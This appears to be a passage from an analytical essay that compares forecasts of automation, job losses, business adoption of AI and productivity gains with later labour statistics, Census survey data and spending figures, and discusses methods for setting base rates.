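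The two exercises conflict less than they seem to, because they graded different people. Arb graded writers famous for fiction, and collected all the predictions it could find in their essays and interviews. Luu graded people famous for forecasting, a kind of fame that may favour dramatic claims. The graders also treated difficulty differently. Arb recorded the difficulty of each prediction, which a plain percentage doesn't show. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100 per cent in Luu's marking, largely by making conservative predictions and betting against other people's bold ones. His score may reflect how often bold claims fail as much as his own skill.

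Neither exercise had a baseline from the time, such as a 1964 poll that asked well-informed people the same questions. The more favourable reading is explicitly based on an impression of how hard the questions were.

### Why the audits teach less than they seem to

Muehlhauser looked into these audits in 2019 to find out how far ahead people can forecast. He commissioned Mullins's study because the existing ones were hard to learn from, but he had many of the same difficulties with hers.

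The most important problem with published hit rates is that graders can score only forecasts precise enough to check, so the vaguest claims are left out. Others drop out for lack of data. Mullins's team extracted 769 forecasts and reached a verdict on 435. The rest went ungraded, mostly because the team ran out of time or could not find reliable enough information. The hit rate among the graded forecasts was 35 per cent, but the overall rate would be 20 per cent if every ungraded forecast had failed and 63 per cent if every one had come true.

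Nobody knows whether this selection raises or lowers the measured success rate. Precise forecasts may come from subjects with good statistics and steady trends, which are easier to predict. But a precise forecast is also easier to prove wrong, while a generous grader can usually find a reading under which a vague one came true.

Even forecasts that give exact numbers can be hard to check. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000 at about 232 million. Mullins's team found two sources to check it against, but they disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

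Muehlhauser also doubted that the forecasters had much reason to be careful. As far as he could tell, nobody connected with the best-known exercises had ever checked the results. Forecasters who expect to be scored might do better. The audits can't show which methods cause accuracy, because different people used different methods on different questions. He also found the random-guess comparisons in the Tauri Group's studies unconvincing, and was unsure how far the results applied to his foundation's own forecasts. They may not apply well to AI either, since the audited documents deal mostly with satellites, weapons, energy, food and population, and hardly at all with how software affects office jobs.

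### Three base rates for a five-year claim

An imperfect base rate is still better than none, and there are several ways to estimate one. The test case here is an invented forecast from January 2021 that "AI will take over customer service within five years", where "take over" means that the number of American customer service representatives falls by more than half. The number didn't fall that far, but a base rate for the forecast can use only information that was available in January 2021.

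The most obvious method is to use the hit rate of similar dated claims. In the Tauri Group's first round, technology forecasts up to ten years ahead came true 38 to 39 per cent of the time. But the statement is about jobs, so it is partly an economic forecast. Economic forecasts in Mullins's study succeeded 18 per cent of the time, although all of them looked at least ten years ahead. The timing criteria also differ. Under the 30 per cent rule, a five-year forecast succeeds if the event happens between three and a half and six and a half years later, whereas a "within five years" forecast would come true if the event happened in year one and fail if it happened in year six.

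Another method ignores experts and asks only how long the event has failed to happen. The rule of succession, which goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, assumes that an event has the same unknown chance *p* every year, and that before any evidence every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. Each year without the event makes high values less plausible, so after *n* such years the weight on each value is proportional to (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Averaging the chance of five more quiet years, (1 − *p*)⁵, over those weights gives (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 6). The chance that the event happens in the next five years is therefore

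1 − (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 6) = 5 ÷ (*n* + 6)

Laplace's rule of succession gives a 31 per cent chance that an event will happen within five years if it hasn't happened in the past 10, and an 8 per cent chance if it hasn't happened in the past 60. A forecast about customer service gets the higher figure if the count starts around 2011, when voice assistants were arriving on phones, and the lower one if it starts around 1961, in the early years of AI research. Neither starting year is clearly wrong, and the rule gives no way to choose between them.

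The rule also gives high probabilities to events that people have only recently started waiting for. With *n* = 0, it gives any newly imagined event an 83 per cent chance of happening within five years, because it assumes at the outset that a yearly chance of 90 per cent is as plausible as one of 1 per cent. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative, puts more weight on values near 0 and 1, and it cuts the two customer-service figures to about 18 and 4 per cent.

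Adoption lags, the time earlier technologies took to spread, give a third base rate. The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated in 2010, from data on 15 technologies in 166 countries, that countries adopted technologies an average of 45 years after their invention, and that newer technologies arrived faster. That average includes many poor countries, so the lag in the United States should be shorter. It also measures when a technology arrives in a country, not when it becomes common there or changes employment. Electricity took two to four decades to raise productivity in American factories.

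A forecaster can turn an average wait of *L* years into a rough probability by assuming the chance is the same every year. The probability within five years is then 1 − e^(−5/*L*), which is 11 per cent for an average wait of 45 years, 22 per cent for 20 years and 39 per cent for 10 years. These figures are probably too high for a short deadline, because firms usually adopt new technology slowly at first.

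| Method | Choice that drives the answer | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate of similar claims | Technology forecasts up to ten years ahead | 38–39 per cent |
| Hit rate of similar claims | Economic forecasts ten or more years ahead | 18 per cent |
| Rule of succession | Counting from 2011 | 31 per cent |
| Rule of succession | Counting from 1961 | 8 per cent |
| Adoption lags | Average wait of 20 years | 22 per cent |
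| Adoption lags | Average wait of 45 years | 11 per cent |

The answers differ because the methods use different information. Hit rates partly reflect the forecaster's judgment, since they come from predictions by people who had a reason to think the event likely. The rule of succession leaves that judgment out, so it would give a serious forecast and a wild guess the same probability. Adoption lags assume that a usable technology already exists, which was doubtful for customer service in January 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT.

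All three also leave out the size of the predicted change. Most of the forecasts and technologies behind these figures concern whether something would exist, spread or reach a certain level, and halving a workforce of 2.8 million people in five years is more extreme than most of them. A better starting estimate is therefore in the lower half of the table, perhaps 10 to 20 per cent. A forecaster who said 15 per cent would have a Brier score of 0.02, compared with 0.09 for the 30 per cent in the checkable version, but one outcome can't show which method is best. The weaker reading, that staff numbers would merely shrink, needs its own base rate. The best one would be the share of large occupations that shrank in past five-year periods, which anyone can calculate from old Bureau of Labor Statistics counts.

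Converting a base rate from one period to another assumes that the rate is steady. Tetlock and colleagues give the usual formula, 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵀ, where *f* is the chance in one period and *T* the number of periods. A yearly chance of 1 per cent becomes 63 per cent over a century. People who skip the formula tend to add the yearly figures, which gives 100 per cent, or to repeat the yearly figure, which gives 1 per cent. In Tetlock and colleagues' border questions, 23 per cent of the listed changes happened within 25 years. At a steady rate, that implies about 5 per cent in any five years, but 10 per cent happened in the first five.

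### Whether AI is too fast for its reference class

One objection is that AI moves faster than the satellites, power stations and factory motors behind these figures. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, which an average that includes nineteenth-century technologies would not predict. The audits partly support this objection, since forecasts about computing were the most accurate in Albright's study and those about information technologies did best in Kott and Perconti's. Both suggest that forecasters can do much better than the average for all fields when a technology improves along a measured trend.

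Most of that evidence is about what technology can do, though, not about jobs, which is what "take over customer service" refers to. How quickly individuals adopt a tool they can sign up for free is weak evidence of how quickly employers with contracts and staff will adopt it.

How far a forecaster should move from the base rate depends on how much more likely the new evidence is if the claim will come true than if it won't. If a forecaster starts at 15 per cent, evidence that is three times as likely if the claim will come true raises the estimate to about 35 per cent. Reaching 80 per cent takes evidence that is about 23 times as likely. An impressive demonstration is rarely such strong evidence, because demonstrations also preceded many technologies that arrived late or never.

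The best evidence for departing from the base rate is a change in the quantity being forecast. To halve in five years, an occupation has to shrink by about 13 per cent a year. The number of customer service representatives fell by 4.8 per cent in the year to May 2025, which is fast by recent standards, but at that rate the number would take about 14 years to halve. A yearly fall of 10 per cent would be a good reason to abandon the base rate, and a stronger one than better chatbots alone. A run of correct short-range forecasts from the same person or model would also count, provided they were about jobs and not test scores. So would heavy staff cuts without later rehiring at firms that adopted AI early, if other firms were following at a measurable rate.

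Base rates fail badly when the world breaks with the past. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of nuclear war, which specialists in 1997 thought less likely than other respondents did. No war came, so the specialists scored better. If one had broken out by 2007, the specialists' average Brier score across the 10- and 25-year questions would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. For catastrophic events, Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score, which gives forecasters more reason not to dismiss a remote danger.

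## Forecasts of automation and job losses against labour statistics

Some well-known forecasts about automation and jobs are now old enough to compare with labour statistics. In 2013 two Oxford researchers put 47 per cent of American jobs at high risk of automation. Since 2016 the World Economic Forum has surveyed large employers about how they expect work to change. Journalists and politicians have often quoted the Oxford estimate and the survey results as forecasts of how many people machines will put out of work.

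### The World Economic Forum's job totals

Every edition of the World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs* report forecasts how many jobs will disappear and how many will appear by a certain year. The editions came out in 2016, 2018, 2020, 2023 and 2025.

| Edition | Forecast for | Jobs lost | Jobs created | Net change | Expected cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2020 | 7.1 million | 2 million | −5.1 million | All trends |
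| 2018 | 2022 | 75 million | 133 million | +58 million | Machines taking over tasks |
| 2020 | 2025 | 85 million | 97 million | +12 million | Machines taking over tasks |
| 2023 | 2027 | 83 million | 69 million | −14 million | All trends |
| 2025 | 2030 | 92 million | 170 million | +78 million | All trends |

The net figure has changed sign three times, partly because the editions count different things. "All trends" includes ageing populations, trade barriers and climate policy as well as technology. In the 2025 edition, farmworkers alone gain 35 million jobs, mainly because of efforts to cut emissions and adapt to climate change. AI and information processing account for 11 million of the new jobs and 9 million of the lost ones, so quoting the 92 million as jobs lost to AI overstates the employers' forecast about tenfold.

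Nobody can check these totals, even after the deadline, because no statistical office counts the jobs that technology destroys and creates. The Pew question of 2014 has the same problem. Suppose a bank has 1,000 fewer clerks and 1,000 more analysts than five years ago. Official occupational counts will show both changes, but not whether the clerks lost their jobs to software or to a merger. The forecast periods ending in 2022 and 2025 also included a pandemic that eliminated and restored far more jobs than any new technology did.

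The companies the Forum surveyed in 2020 expected shrinking roles to fall from 15.4 to 9 per cent of their workforce, a drop of 6.4 points, and growing roles to rise from 7.8 to 13.5 per cent, a gain of only 5.7 points. Yet the Forum's totals for 26 economies show 12 million more jobs appearing than disappearing. That net gain must therefore come from the way the Forum scaled up the answers.

The World Economic Forum's 2023 survey covered 803 companies with 11.3 million workers, an average of about 14,000 each. The Forum used it to forecast changes among 673 million jobs, so each worker at a surveyed company represented about 60 others, many of them in small firms that may automate much more slowly. The Forum warns that its 2025 results describe selected parts of the global workforce.

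### The share of tasks that machines do

Since 2018 the Forum has also asked executives in its surveys what share of work tasks machines do now and what share they expect machines to do in a few years. Those forecasts can be checked, at least roughly, against later editions.

| Edition | Machines' share at the time | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 29 per cent | 42 per cent by 2022 |
| 2020 | 33 per cent | 47 per cent by 2025 |
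| 2023 | 34 per cent | 42 per cent by 2027 |

The 2023 figure, the closest to the 2022 deadline, is eight points below the forecast. A baseline of "no change" since 2018 would have missed by only five. The 2020 forecast was also far off by 2023. A steady rise would have taken the share to about 40 per cent by then, but employers reported an increase of one point. They then lowered their expectations and forecast 42 per cent by 2027, the same level that the 2018 forecast had given for 2022.

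These shares are executives' impressions, not measurements, and the mix of companies changed between editions, so the one-point rise could be noise. That matters less here because employers expected a much larger rise. Their adoption forecasts were too optimistic about how fast they would automate their own companies.

The forecast that machines would do 47 per cent of tasks by 2025 is hard to score because the Forum changed its question that year. Executives now divided tasks between those done mainly by people (47 per cent), mainly by technology (22 per cent) and by both together (30 per cent), a category the earlier surveys lacked. If half of the shared work counts as the machines', their share was 37 per cent, ten points below the forecast. If none of it counts, their share was 22 per cent, lower than in 2018. If all of it counts, their share was 52 per cent, and employers had forecast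 too little automation. The forecast was exactly right only if 25 of the 30 shared points count as the machines'.

The new question describes work with AI assistants better than the old one did, but the Forum could have asked both in 2025. That would have settled the old forecast and shown how to convert one series into the other.

The lists of growing and shrinking occupations are easier to compare with official counts, though employers' expectations can change quickly. In the 2023 edition, employers expected the number of graphic designers to grow moderately. Two years later, they ranked the occupation just outside the ten declining fastest.

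### How Frey and Osborne reached 47 per cent

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Frey and Osborne asked which existing jobs computers and robots could take over, not how many they would. At an Oxford workshop, they and a group of machine-learning researchers first labelled 70 occupations, giving each a 1 if they thought current equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not.

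They then described each occupation with nine scores from O\*NET, the US Labor Department's database of what jobs involve. The scores covered three abilities that machines lacked: handling objects in awkward conditions, creativity, and social intelligence. A statistical model learned how the scores related to the 70 labels, then estimated the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. Frey and Osborne called an occupation high risk if its probability was above 70 per cent. Those occupations accounted for 47 per cent of American jobs in 2010.

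To test the model, the researchers trained it on half of the labelled occupations and had it predict the labels of the rest. It scored 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The score shows that the model could reproduce their opinions, but not that those opinions were right.

In *Behind the headline number* (2019), the Australian economists Coelli and Borland questioned some of the labels. They doubted, for instance, that anyone who had read the list of accountants' tasks could call the job fully automatable, since much of it involves interpreting information. That objection looks weaker now that language models can read and interpret documents. Their criticism of the cut-off has held up better. Lowering it from 70 to 50 per cent puts 64 per cent of jobs at high risk, while raising it to 90 per cent reduces that share to 31 per cent. They also found that jobs requiring more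 manual dexterity tended to get higher probabilities of automation, although Frey and Osborne had chosen dexterity as an obstacle to it.

Other researchers objected that people with the same job title do different work. *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* accounted for these differences and concluded that 9 per cent of jobs across 21 countries were automatable. A later estimate by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, put 14 per cent of jobs at high risk, and 10 per cent in the United States. Osborne and Frey (2018), in *Automation and the future of work*, replied that truck drivers' tasks do not differ enough to explain such a gap between estimates. They also pointed out that the 9 per cent study used workers' sex and income as inputs, so a female taxi driver with a doctorate would be rated at lower risk of automation than a male taxi driver without one. Coelli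 and Borland partly agreed, and attributed the lower figure mostly to the study's broad occupational groups.

Labour statistics can't settle this argument, because all three figures are estimates of what machines could do. Frey and Osborne wrote that no one could tell whether an occupation was truly automatable until it had been automated, "at some indeterminate point in the future". An occupation that survives therefore never counts as a miss, so the 47 per cent estimate, as worded, can't be proved wrong.

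### How the estimate acquired a date

Frey and Osborne described the high-risk jobs as potentially automatable over an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two", and said they had not tried to estimate how many would actually be automated. But they suggested reading the probabilities as a rough timeline, with the highest-risk occupations likely to be replaced "relatively soon".

Journalists and commentators stated the estimate more firmly. Gizmodo's *45 percent of American jobs will be done by computers* gave the date in its headline as "in 20 years". Big Think reported a venture capitalist's claim that every developed country would lose up to 47 per cent of its jobs within 25 years, which he credited to the Oxford study. The New Statesman was more careful and kept the words "at risk", but it also gave a date, the 2030s.

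In 2018 Osborne and Frey objected that their study "wasn't even a prediction" and had said nothing about pace, but it did mention a decade or two. Two years later Frey told the New Statesman that the study was the most methodologically solid "prediction" available, although he also complained that people confused jobs at risk with jobs that would disappear.

The popular version of the 2013 forecast cannot be checked until its 20 years end in 2033. *Oops* (2022), from the American technology think tank ITIF, took the claim to be that technology would probably eliminate 47 per cent of jobs over that period, and declared it wrong after nine years, when the US had added 16 million jobs. But total employment can rise while particular occupations collapse.

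ITIF's comparison of occupations is a better test of the forecasts so far. Employment of insurance underwriters, which ITIF took to be the occupation most at risk of automation, grew by 16.4 per cent. Employment of recreational therapists, supposedly the safest occupation, fell by 8.9 per cent. Across all occupations, higher risk went with slightly worse job growth. The correlation was 0.26, so risk scores accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation in job growth.

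Coelli and Borland did a more careful check using official counts for 701 American occupations from 2013 to 2018. Employment grew by about 7.4 per cent in high-risk occupations and by 10.9 per cent in the others. If all the high-risk jobs had been disappearing at an even pace over 20 years, a quarter would have gone by 2018. The number of personal care aides, another high-risk occupation, nearly doubled to more than 2 million.

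Occupations that Frey and Osborne rated certain to be automatable grew 6.6 percentage points less, on average, than those they rated impossible to automate. That difference shrank to 2.7 points, and was no longer statistically significant, once Coelli and Borland accounted for whether the work was routine. Economists had been sorting jobs that way since 2003, because computers replace people most easily in tasks that follow explicit rules. Routine office and sales jobs grew by about 1 per cent in those five years, while other groups grew by 11 or 12 per cent. Frey and Osborne's probabilities therefore predicted job growth better than assuming that all occupations grow alike, but they added no statistically significant information beyond whether the work was routine.

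### The OECD's check

Georgieff and Milanez, in *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?*, ran a similar test with data from 21 countries for 2012 to 2019. They used the OECD's risk estimates, the source of the 14 per cent figure, so their result is only indirect evidence about the 47 per cent figure. An OECD brief of the same name (2021) reports the findings for 38 occupations.

Employment grew by 6 per cent on average in the half of occupations at higher risk of automation and by 18 per cent in the other half. Total employment rose in all 21 countries, from 3.3 per cent in Finland to 23.5 per cent in Ireland. Some of the growth in every country was recovery from the financial crisis. Countries with more high-risk jobs did not have slower job growth, possibly because automation made goods cheaper, which increased demand.

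The result supports the ranking of occupations. The few that shrank, including clerical support workers, metalworkers and printers, had all been rated high-risk at the start. But the ranking was far off for some occupations. Food preparation assistants had the highest risk rating and the second-fastest growth, behind information technology professionals.

The typical high-risk occupation was still growing seven years later, which is evidence against the popular belief that "high risk" means jobs will soon disappear. But this doesn't show how much automation slowed that growth. Without new machines, the riskier occupations might have grown by 18 per cent like the others, or still by only 6 per cent because demand for their products was weak. The OECD also found harms that don't appear in employment totals. Job tenure fell more in riskier occupations, by about an extra month over the seven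 years for every ten points of extra risk. Less-educated workers became more concentrated in the riskiest jobs, and their employment rate held up largely because there were fewer of them.

Studies of AI in the same period found little sign of job losses either. Hyee, in *Technological change and the labour market*, reviews several of them, including a US Census Bureau survey of more than 300,000 firms covering 2016 to 2018. Among firms that used AI, 26 per cent said AI had increased their employment and fewer than 10 per cent said it had reduced employment. Hyee warns that all this evidence comes from a time when few firms used AI, and almost all of it predates ChatGPT.

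### What Frey and Osborne changed their minds about

In 2013 Frey and Osborne rated journalists, software engineers and art directors as being at low risk of automation. In *Generative AI and the Future of Work* (2023), they conceded that AI could now do many creative tasks that recombine existing ideas, and could replace people in many conversations that don't happen face to face. They still expected humans to keep work that depends on personal trust, happens in unpredictable physical surroundings or leaves no room for serious mistakes.

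They also changed their view of how automation would affect workers, arguing that generative AI would mostly make jobs easier, so that more people could do them and experienced workers would face more competition. As an example, they used Uber. Satellite navigation made taxi drivers' knowledge of the streets less valuable, and when Uber entered a city, drivers' hourly earnings fell by about 10 per cent, but the number of drivers did not fall. In one study they cited, an AI assistant raised customer service agents' productivity by 14 per cent, with the largest gains among novices.

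The reappraisal's new predictions are no easier to score than the old one. Frey and Osborne expected call centre operators, telemarketers and travel agents to "vanish", but gave no date, so the recent fall in American customer service jobs neither confirms nor refutes the forecast. They also thought language models might be close to the limit of their abilities without major breakthroughs. Models have improved greatly since then, but whether the forecast was wrong depends on what counts as a "breakthrough".

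### Employment since ChatGPT

The most prominent evidence that generative AI has already eliminated jobs concerns young Americans. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, 2025) analysed monthly records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for millions of workers. They ranked occupations by how much of the work language models could do, then compared employment by age group. From late 2022 to July 2025, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 13 per cent in the most exposed occupations relative to the least exposed. Employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The comparison controls for anything that affected a whole firm equally, such as a bad year for sales.

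*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked a survey of 25,000 workers in Denmark to official records of their pay and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software development, accounting and customer support. Workers who used chatbots saved about 3 per cent of their time, but their earnings and hours changed no differently from those of other workers. The first version of the study ruled out average effects larger than 1 per cent.

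Both results can be right. If workers aged 22 to 25 hold 8 per cent of the jobs in an exposed occupation, a 13 per cent fall in their number would cut the occupation's total employment by about 1 per cent (0.08 × 13). That is roughly the smallest average effect the Danish study could detect. The Danish data also end in 2024, and Danish employers may have responded differently from American ones.

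If the payroll result reflects AI, it fits poorly with Frey and Osborne's second forecast. Tools that help novices most should make novices more attractive to hire, yet novices are the group whose employment fell. Firms may be giving AI the simple tasks they used to give novices, so the tools that make novices more productive also leave them less to do.

The 2026 studies described earlier give reason for caution about both results. Frank and colleagues found that interest rates could account for the apparent effect of ChatGPT's release, and higher rates may also explain part of the fall in the payroll records. The payroll study controls for firm-wide shocks, but this doesn't fully rule out interest rates as an explanation, because a firm facing higher borrowing costs may stop hiring junior programmers while keeping its other staff. Meng and Chen showed that a finding of no clear job losses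 can also be too imprecise to rule them out.

If interest rates caused most of the decline, hiring of young people in exposed occupations should recover as rates fall. If AI caused it, the decline should be steepest in the firms that use AI most, whatever happens to rates. Testing for the AI effect would mean linking the payroll records, which don't show whether a firm used AI, to a survey of firms' AI use.

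## Forecasts of business adoption, spending and productivity against measured figures

The US Census Bureau's survey of AI use by firms provides the cleanest available test of whether businesses can predict their own adoption. Every two weeks the Bureau contacts about 200,000 businesses from a yearly sample of 1.2 million. It asks whether they used AI in the past two weeks and whether they expect to use it during the next six months. The share that answers yes to the second question is a checkable forecast of adoption, but not of spending or productivity.

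### What firms expected and what they did

*Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) reports that 5.4 per cent of firms used AI at the end of February 2024, and that firms' answers implied a rate of about 6.6 per cent by early autumn. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that use grew by 3.9 percentage points, or 68 per cent, in the year to September 2025, which implies a rate of about 5.7 per cent in September 2024 (3.9 ÷ 0.68). Use had therefore risen by about 0.3 points, compared with the 1.2 points firms expected, so a forecast of no change would have been closer.

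Firms' later forecasts were much more accurate. The table adds three more rounds, with rates from Allen, the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) and the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026). The 2026 rates come from a table of Census results in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, by the consultancy Kent Applied. The last expected rate comes from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

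| Asked in | Using AI then | Expected within six months | Measured six months later | Firms' error | Error of "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 5.4% | 6.6% | About 5.7% | 0.9 points too high | 0.3 too low |
| Early 2025 | About 7% | About 9% | About 9% | Close to zero | About 2 too low |
| November–December 2025 | 17.5% | 21% | 20.9% | Close to zero | 3.4 too low |
| Early April 2026 | 19.8% | 23% at most | 24.6% | At least 1 too low | 4.8 too low |

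The first two rows use the survey's original question about AI and the last two use a broader one, so only figures within the same row are comparable.

Highfill and Samuels, two economists at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, ran a fuller version of this test in *AI Expectations and Outcomes*. They found that adoption was at first slower than firms expected, then briefly faster, and more recently close to expectations. The Bureau's summary, *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, puts the average error at less than two percentage points, though it varied a lot between industries. That accuracy is less impressive for the early years, because the national rate under the original question rose by only about six points in two years, so a forecast of no change would have missed by about 1.5 points over a typical six months.

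The better evidence of skill is that firms anticipated a turning point. Goldschlag, an economist at the Economic Innovation Group think tank, compared each expected rate with the actual rate six months later. In August 2024 the share of firms expecting to use AI began to climb while actual use stayed on its old trend. Actual use started to rise faster about six months later, at the beginning of 2025, which a forecast extending the old trend would have missed.

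The test compares shares of firms, so individual mistakes can cancel out. If three firms in a hundred planned to use AI and didn't, and three others adopted it without having planned to, the forecast looks perfect. The questions also don't quite match, because a firm that tries AI in the third month and drops it in the fifth has met its expectation but doesn't count as a user at the end. Response rates are low too. The rate was about 16 per cent in 2023–24, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports about 10 per cent for the round that began in late 2025. The Bureau adjusts for nonresponse, but the adjustment can't fully correct for firms that ignore the survey because they have no interest in AI.

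### How a change of wording breaks the comparison

Until autumn 2025 the Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", so an accountant who used a chatbot only to write advertisements could truthfully say no. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about use "in any of its business functions", and the measured rate rose almost at once from about 10 per cent to 17 per cent.

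Firms' last forecast under the old question therefore has no matching outcome. About 14 per cent expected to be using AI within six months, by around March 2026, when 19 per cent reported using it under the new question. Without adjustment, the forecast was five points too low. Reported use had jumped by a factor of 1.7, or seven points, when the question changed. Multiplying the forecast by 1.7 gives 24 per cent, which is five points too high, while adding seven points gives 21 per cent, which is two points too high. No single adjustment suits every industry, since Allen found that the new wording raised the reported rate by 47 per cent in professional services and by 159 per cent in manufacturing.

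A conversion factor borrowed from another survey can give the wrong answer. European firms are about five times as likely to use AI for some purpose as to use it in production. Economists at the St. Louis Fed applied that ratio to the American rate of use in production for early 2025 and got 34 per cent, twice what the Census Bureau found when it asked the broader question. Asking each question of a random half of the sample for a few rounds would give a much better conversion.

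The U.S. Census Bureau changed its wording again on 19 October 2026, after an executive order renamed the technology. It now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI (Willison, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, 2026). The measured rate barely moved, from 24.6 per cent in the last round with the old wording to 24.2 and then 25.0 per cent. The share of firms answering "do not know" has reached 13.9 per cent, up from 10 or 11 per cent in late 2025 (IBTimes UK, *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*, 2026). Nobody has shown that the new name caused the increase. But firms that answer "do not know" are included in the total and not counted as users, so the measured rate falls if the question confuses some users.

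A forecast that "most firms will use AI by 2026" could be true or false depending on the data used to score it. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reported that more than half of all businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026. The Census rate that month was about 24 per cent. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) gives a similar payment-based figure of 55.9 per cent, which covers businesses in the payments company Ramp's own transaction data. It also cites a McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten respondents reported regular AI use in their organisations. More than a third of them worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion.

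Firm size explains much of the gap. Businesses with fewer than 50 employees make up 95 per cent of American firms but provide only 27 per cent of jobs, and large firms use AI more. Allen describes a survey of executives that weights each firm by its workforce. In it, AI-using firms employed 78 per cent of workers in November 2025, when the Census rate was 17 per cent.

### Spending and revenue

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a 2024 essay that AI would soon attract investment on an industrial scale. Matthews (2026), in *The AI People Have Been Right a Lot*, credits him with projecting $520 billion of spending on AI infrastructure in 2026, and says that actual spending was on course for $650–700 billion. That would make the projection 20 to 26 per cent too low.

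Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle spent $412 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, about 1.31 per cent of US output, according to the Federal Reserve. They spent $131 billion in the last quarter, an annual rate of $524 billion. The five companies' annualized spending had therefore reached the level projected for 2026 before that year began.

But their accounts also include ordinary warehouses, offices and cloud computing that has nothing to do with AI. If a fifth of the $650–700 billion went on such things, AI spending would be $520–560 billion, and Aschenbrenner's projection would be almost exactly right. The Federal Reserve's figure also leaves out leases, such as those on data centres, and spending by every other company in the world. Including these would raise the total. A fair score needs the same definition of AI spending for the forecast and the measured figure, but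 company accounts seldom separate AI from the rest.

Revenue is easier to define, but a similar problem remains. Matthews says Ajeya Cotra's and Peter Wildeford's end-of-2024 predictions about AI in 2025 were very accurate, and that their errors came mostly from underestimating AI companies' revenue. His essay explains why he was wrong to dismiss such people, so he had a reason to pick the ones who did well.

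Young AI companies often announce annualised revenue, which is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. A company that earned $1 billion in December after growing 10 per cent every month has annualised revenue of $12 billion, but it took in about $7.5 billion over the year. A forecast of $9 billion would be too low for annualised revenue and too high for the year's actual revenue.

Forecasts that proved too high are easier to find for adoption than for spending. Firms overestimated their own use of AI in 2023 and early 2024, just as the large employers in the World Economic Forum's surveys overestimated how many tasks machines would take over. The difference probably arises because a few rich companies can double their spending in a year if their directors agree, while adoption depends on decisions by millions of firms, most of them small.

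### How projections of growth are built

In 2017 the consultancy PwC estimated that AI could add up to $15.7 trillion to world output in 2030, an increase of 14 per cent. About $6.6 trillion would come from higher productivity and the rest from consumers buying better and more personalised products. PwC calculated the total by using a model of the world economy to compare a future with AI to one without it.

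McKinsey's 2018 estimate of $13 trillion by 2030 also came from a simulation, in which about 70 per cent of companies used at least one type of AI by then. The adoption rate is the part of the forecast that can be tested most directly. American firms are far below 70 per cent by the Census measure but already above it by McKinsey's own recent survey.

In 2023, Goldman Sachs economists estimated what share of each occupation's tasks generative AI could do. They assumed that most of the affected workers would keep their jobs and use the time saved to produce more, and they added the output of displaced workers who found new work. They concluded that AI could raise world output by 7 per cent and US productivity growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years. The ten years in the US estimate start once businesses have widely adopted the technology, so the forecast has no fixed deadline.

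The economist Daron Acemoglu got a much smaller figure in 2024 with a simple formula:

productivity gain ≈ share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

He took about 20 per cent of tasks to be exposed to AI and judged that firms would find it worthwhile to automate 23 per cent of those within ten years, or 4.6 per cent of all tasks. With an average cost saving of about 14.4 per cent, total factor productivity (the output from a given amount of labour and capital together) rises by 0.046 × 0.144, or 0.66 per cent, over the decade. That is about 0.07 points a year. Goldman's figure is for labour productivity, or output per hour, which also rises when firms buy more equipment.

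The disagreement comes from the formula's inputs, none of which is implausible, because small differences between them compound. Doubling the share of exposed tasks, the share worth automating and the saving would multiply Acemoglu's result by eight, to about 0.5 points a year. That is within the range of 0.25 to 0.6 points that other economists estimated with a model of separate industries. Karger and colleagues review that estimate and others, including one of 0.5 to 1.3 points.

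No future statistic can show which projection was right, because each is an estimate of the gain compared with a world without AI. If US productivity grows by 2 per cent a year until 2034, the national accounts will be the same whether AI added 0.1 points to an underlying rate of 1.9 or 1.3 points to an underlying rate of 0.7.

Estimates of the underlying rate based on past growth are too rough to isolate a small effect from AI. The Economic Policy Institute's *It makes no sense to 'nowcast' productivity growth* tested how well past averages predict productivity growth over the next five years. For American businesses outside farming, predictions based on the previous ten years were off by an average of 0.87 percentage points a year. That is about twelve times the effect Acemoglu predicted, so he could be exactly right without anyone being able to tell. An effect of 1.5 points would be easier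 to detect, but it is still less than twice the average error.

Comparing places and industries that use AI more with those that use it less avoids the need for a national baseline. Makridis, Highfill and Samuels, in *AI Utilization and Economic Performance*, found that output grew more after 2020 in the state-level industries where more workers reported using AI. The pattern disappeared when they measured use with the Census survey, which they could match only by industry. They call their estimates "descriptive rather than causal", and the link could run the other way, since growing firms may have more money for new tools.

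When managers are asked about AI's effect on their firm, they have to estimate what would have happened without it. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported that AI had had no impact on employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. Yet on average they predicted that over the next three years it would raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and cut employment by 0.7 per cent. Employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5 per cent. Repeating the survey in 2029 would show whether executives believe AI had the effects they predicted, which is a weaker test than measuring those effects.

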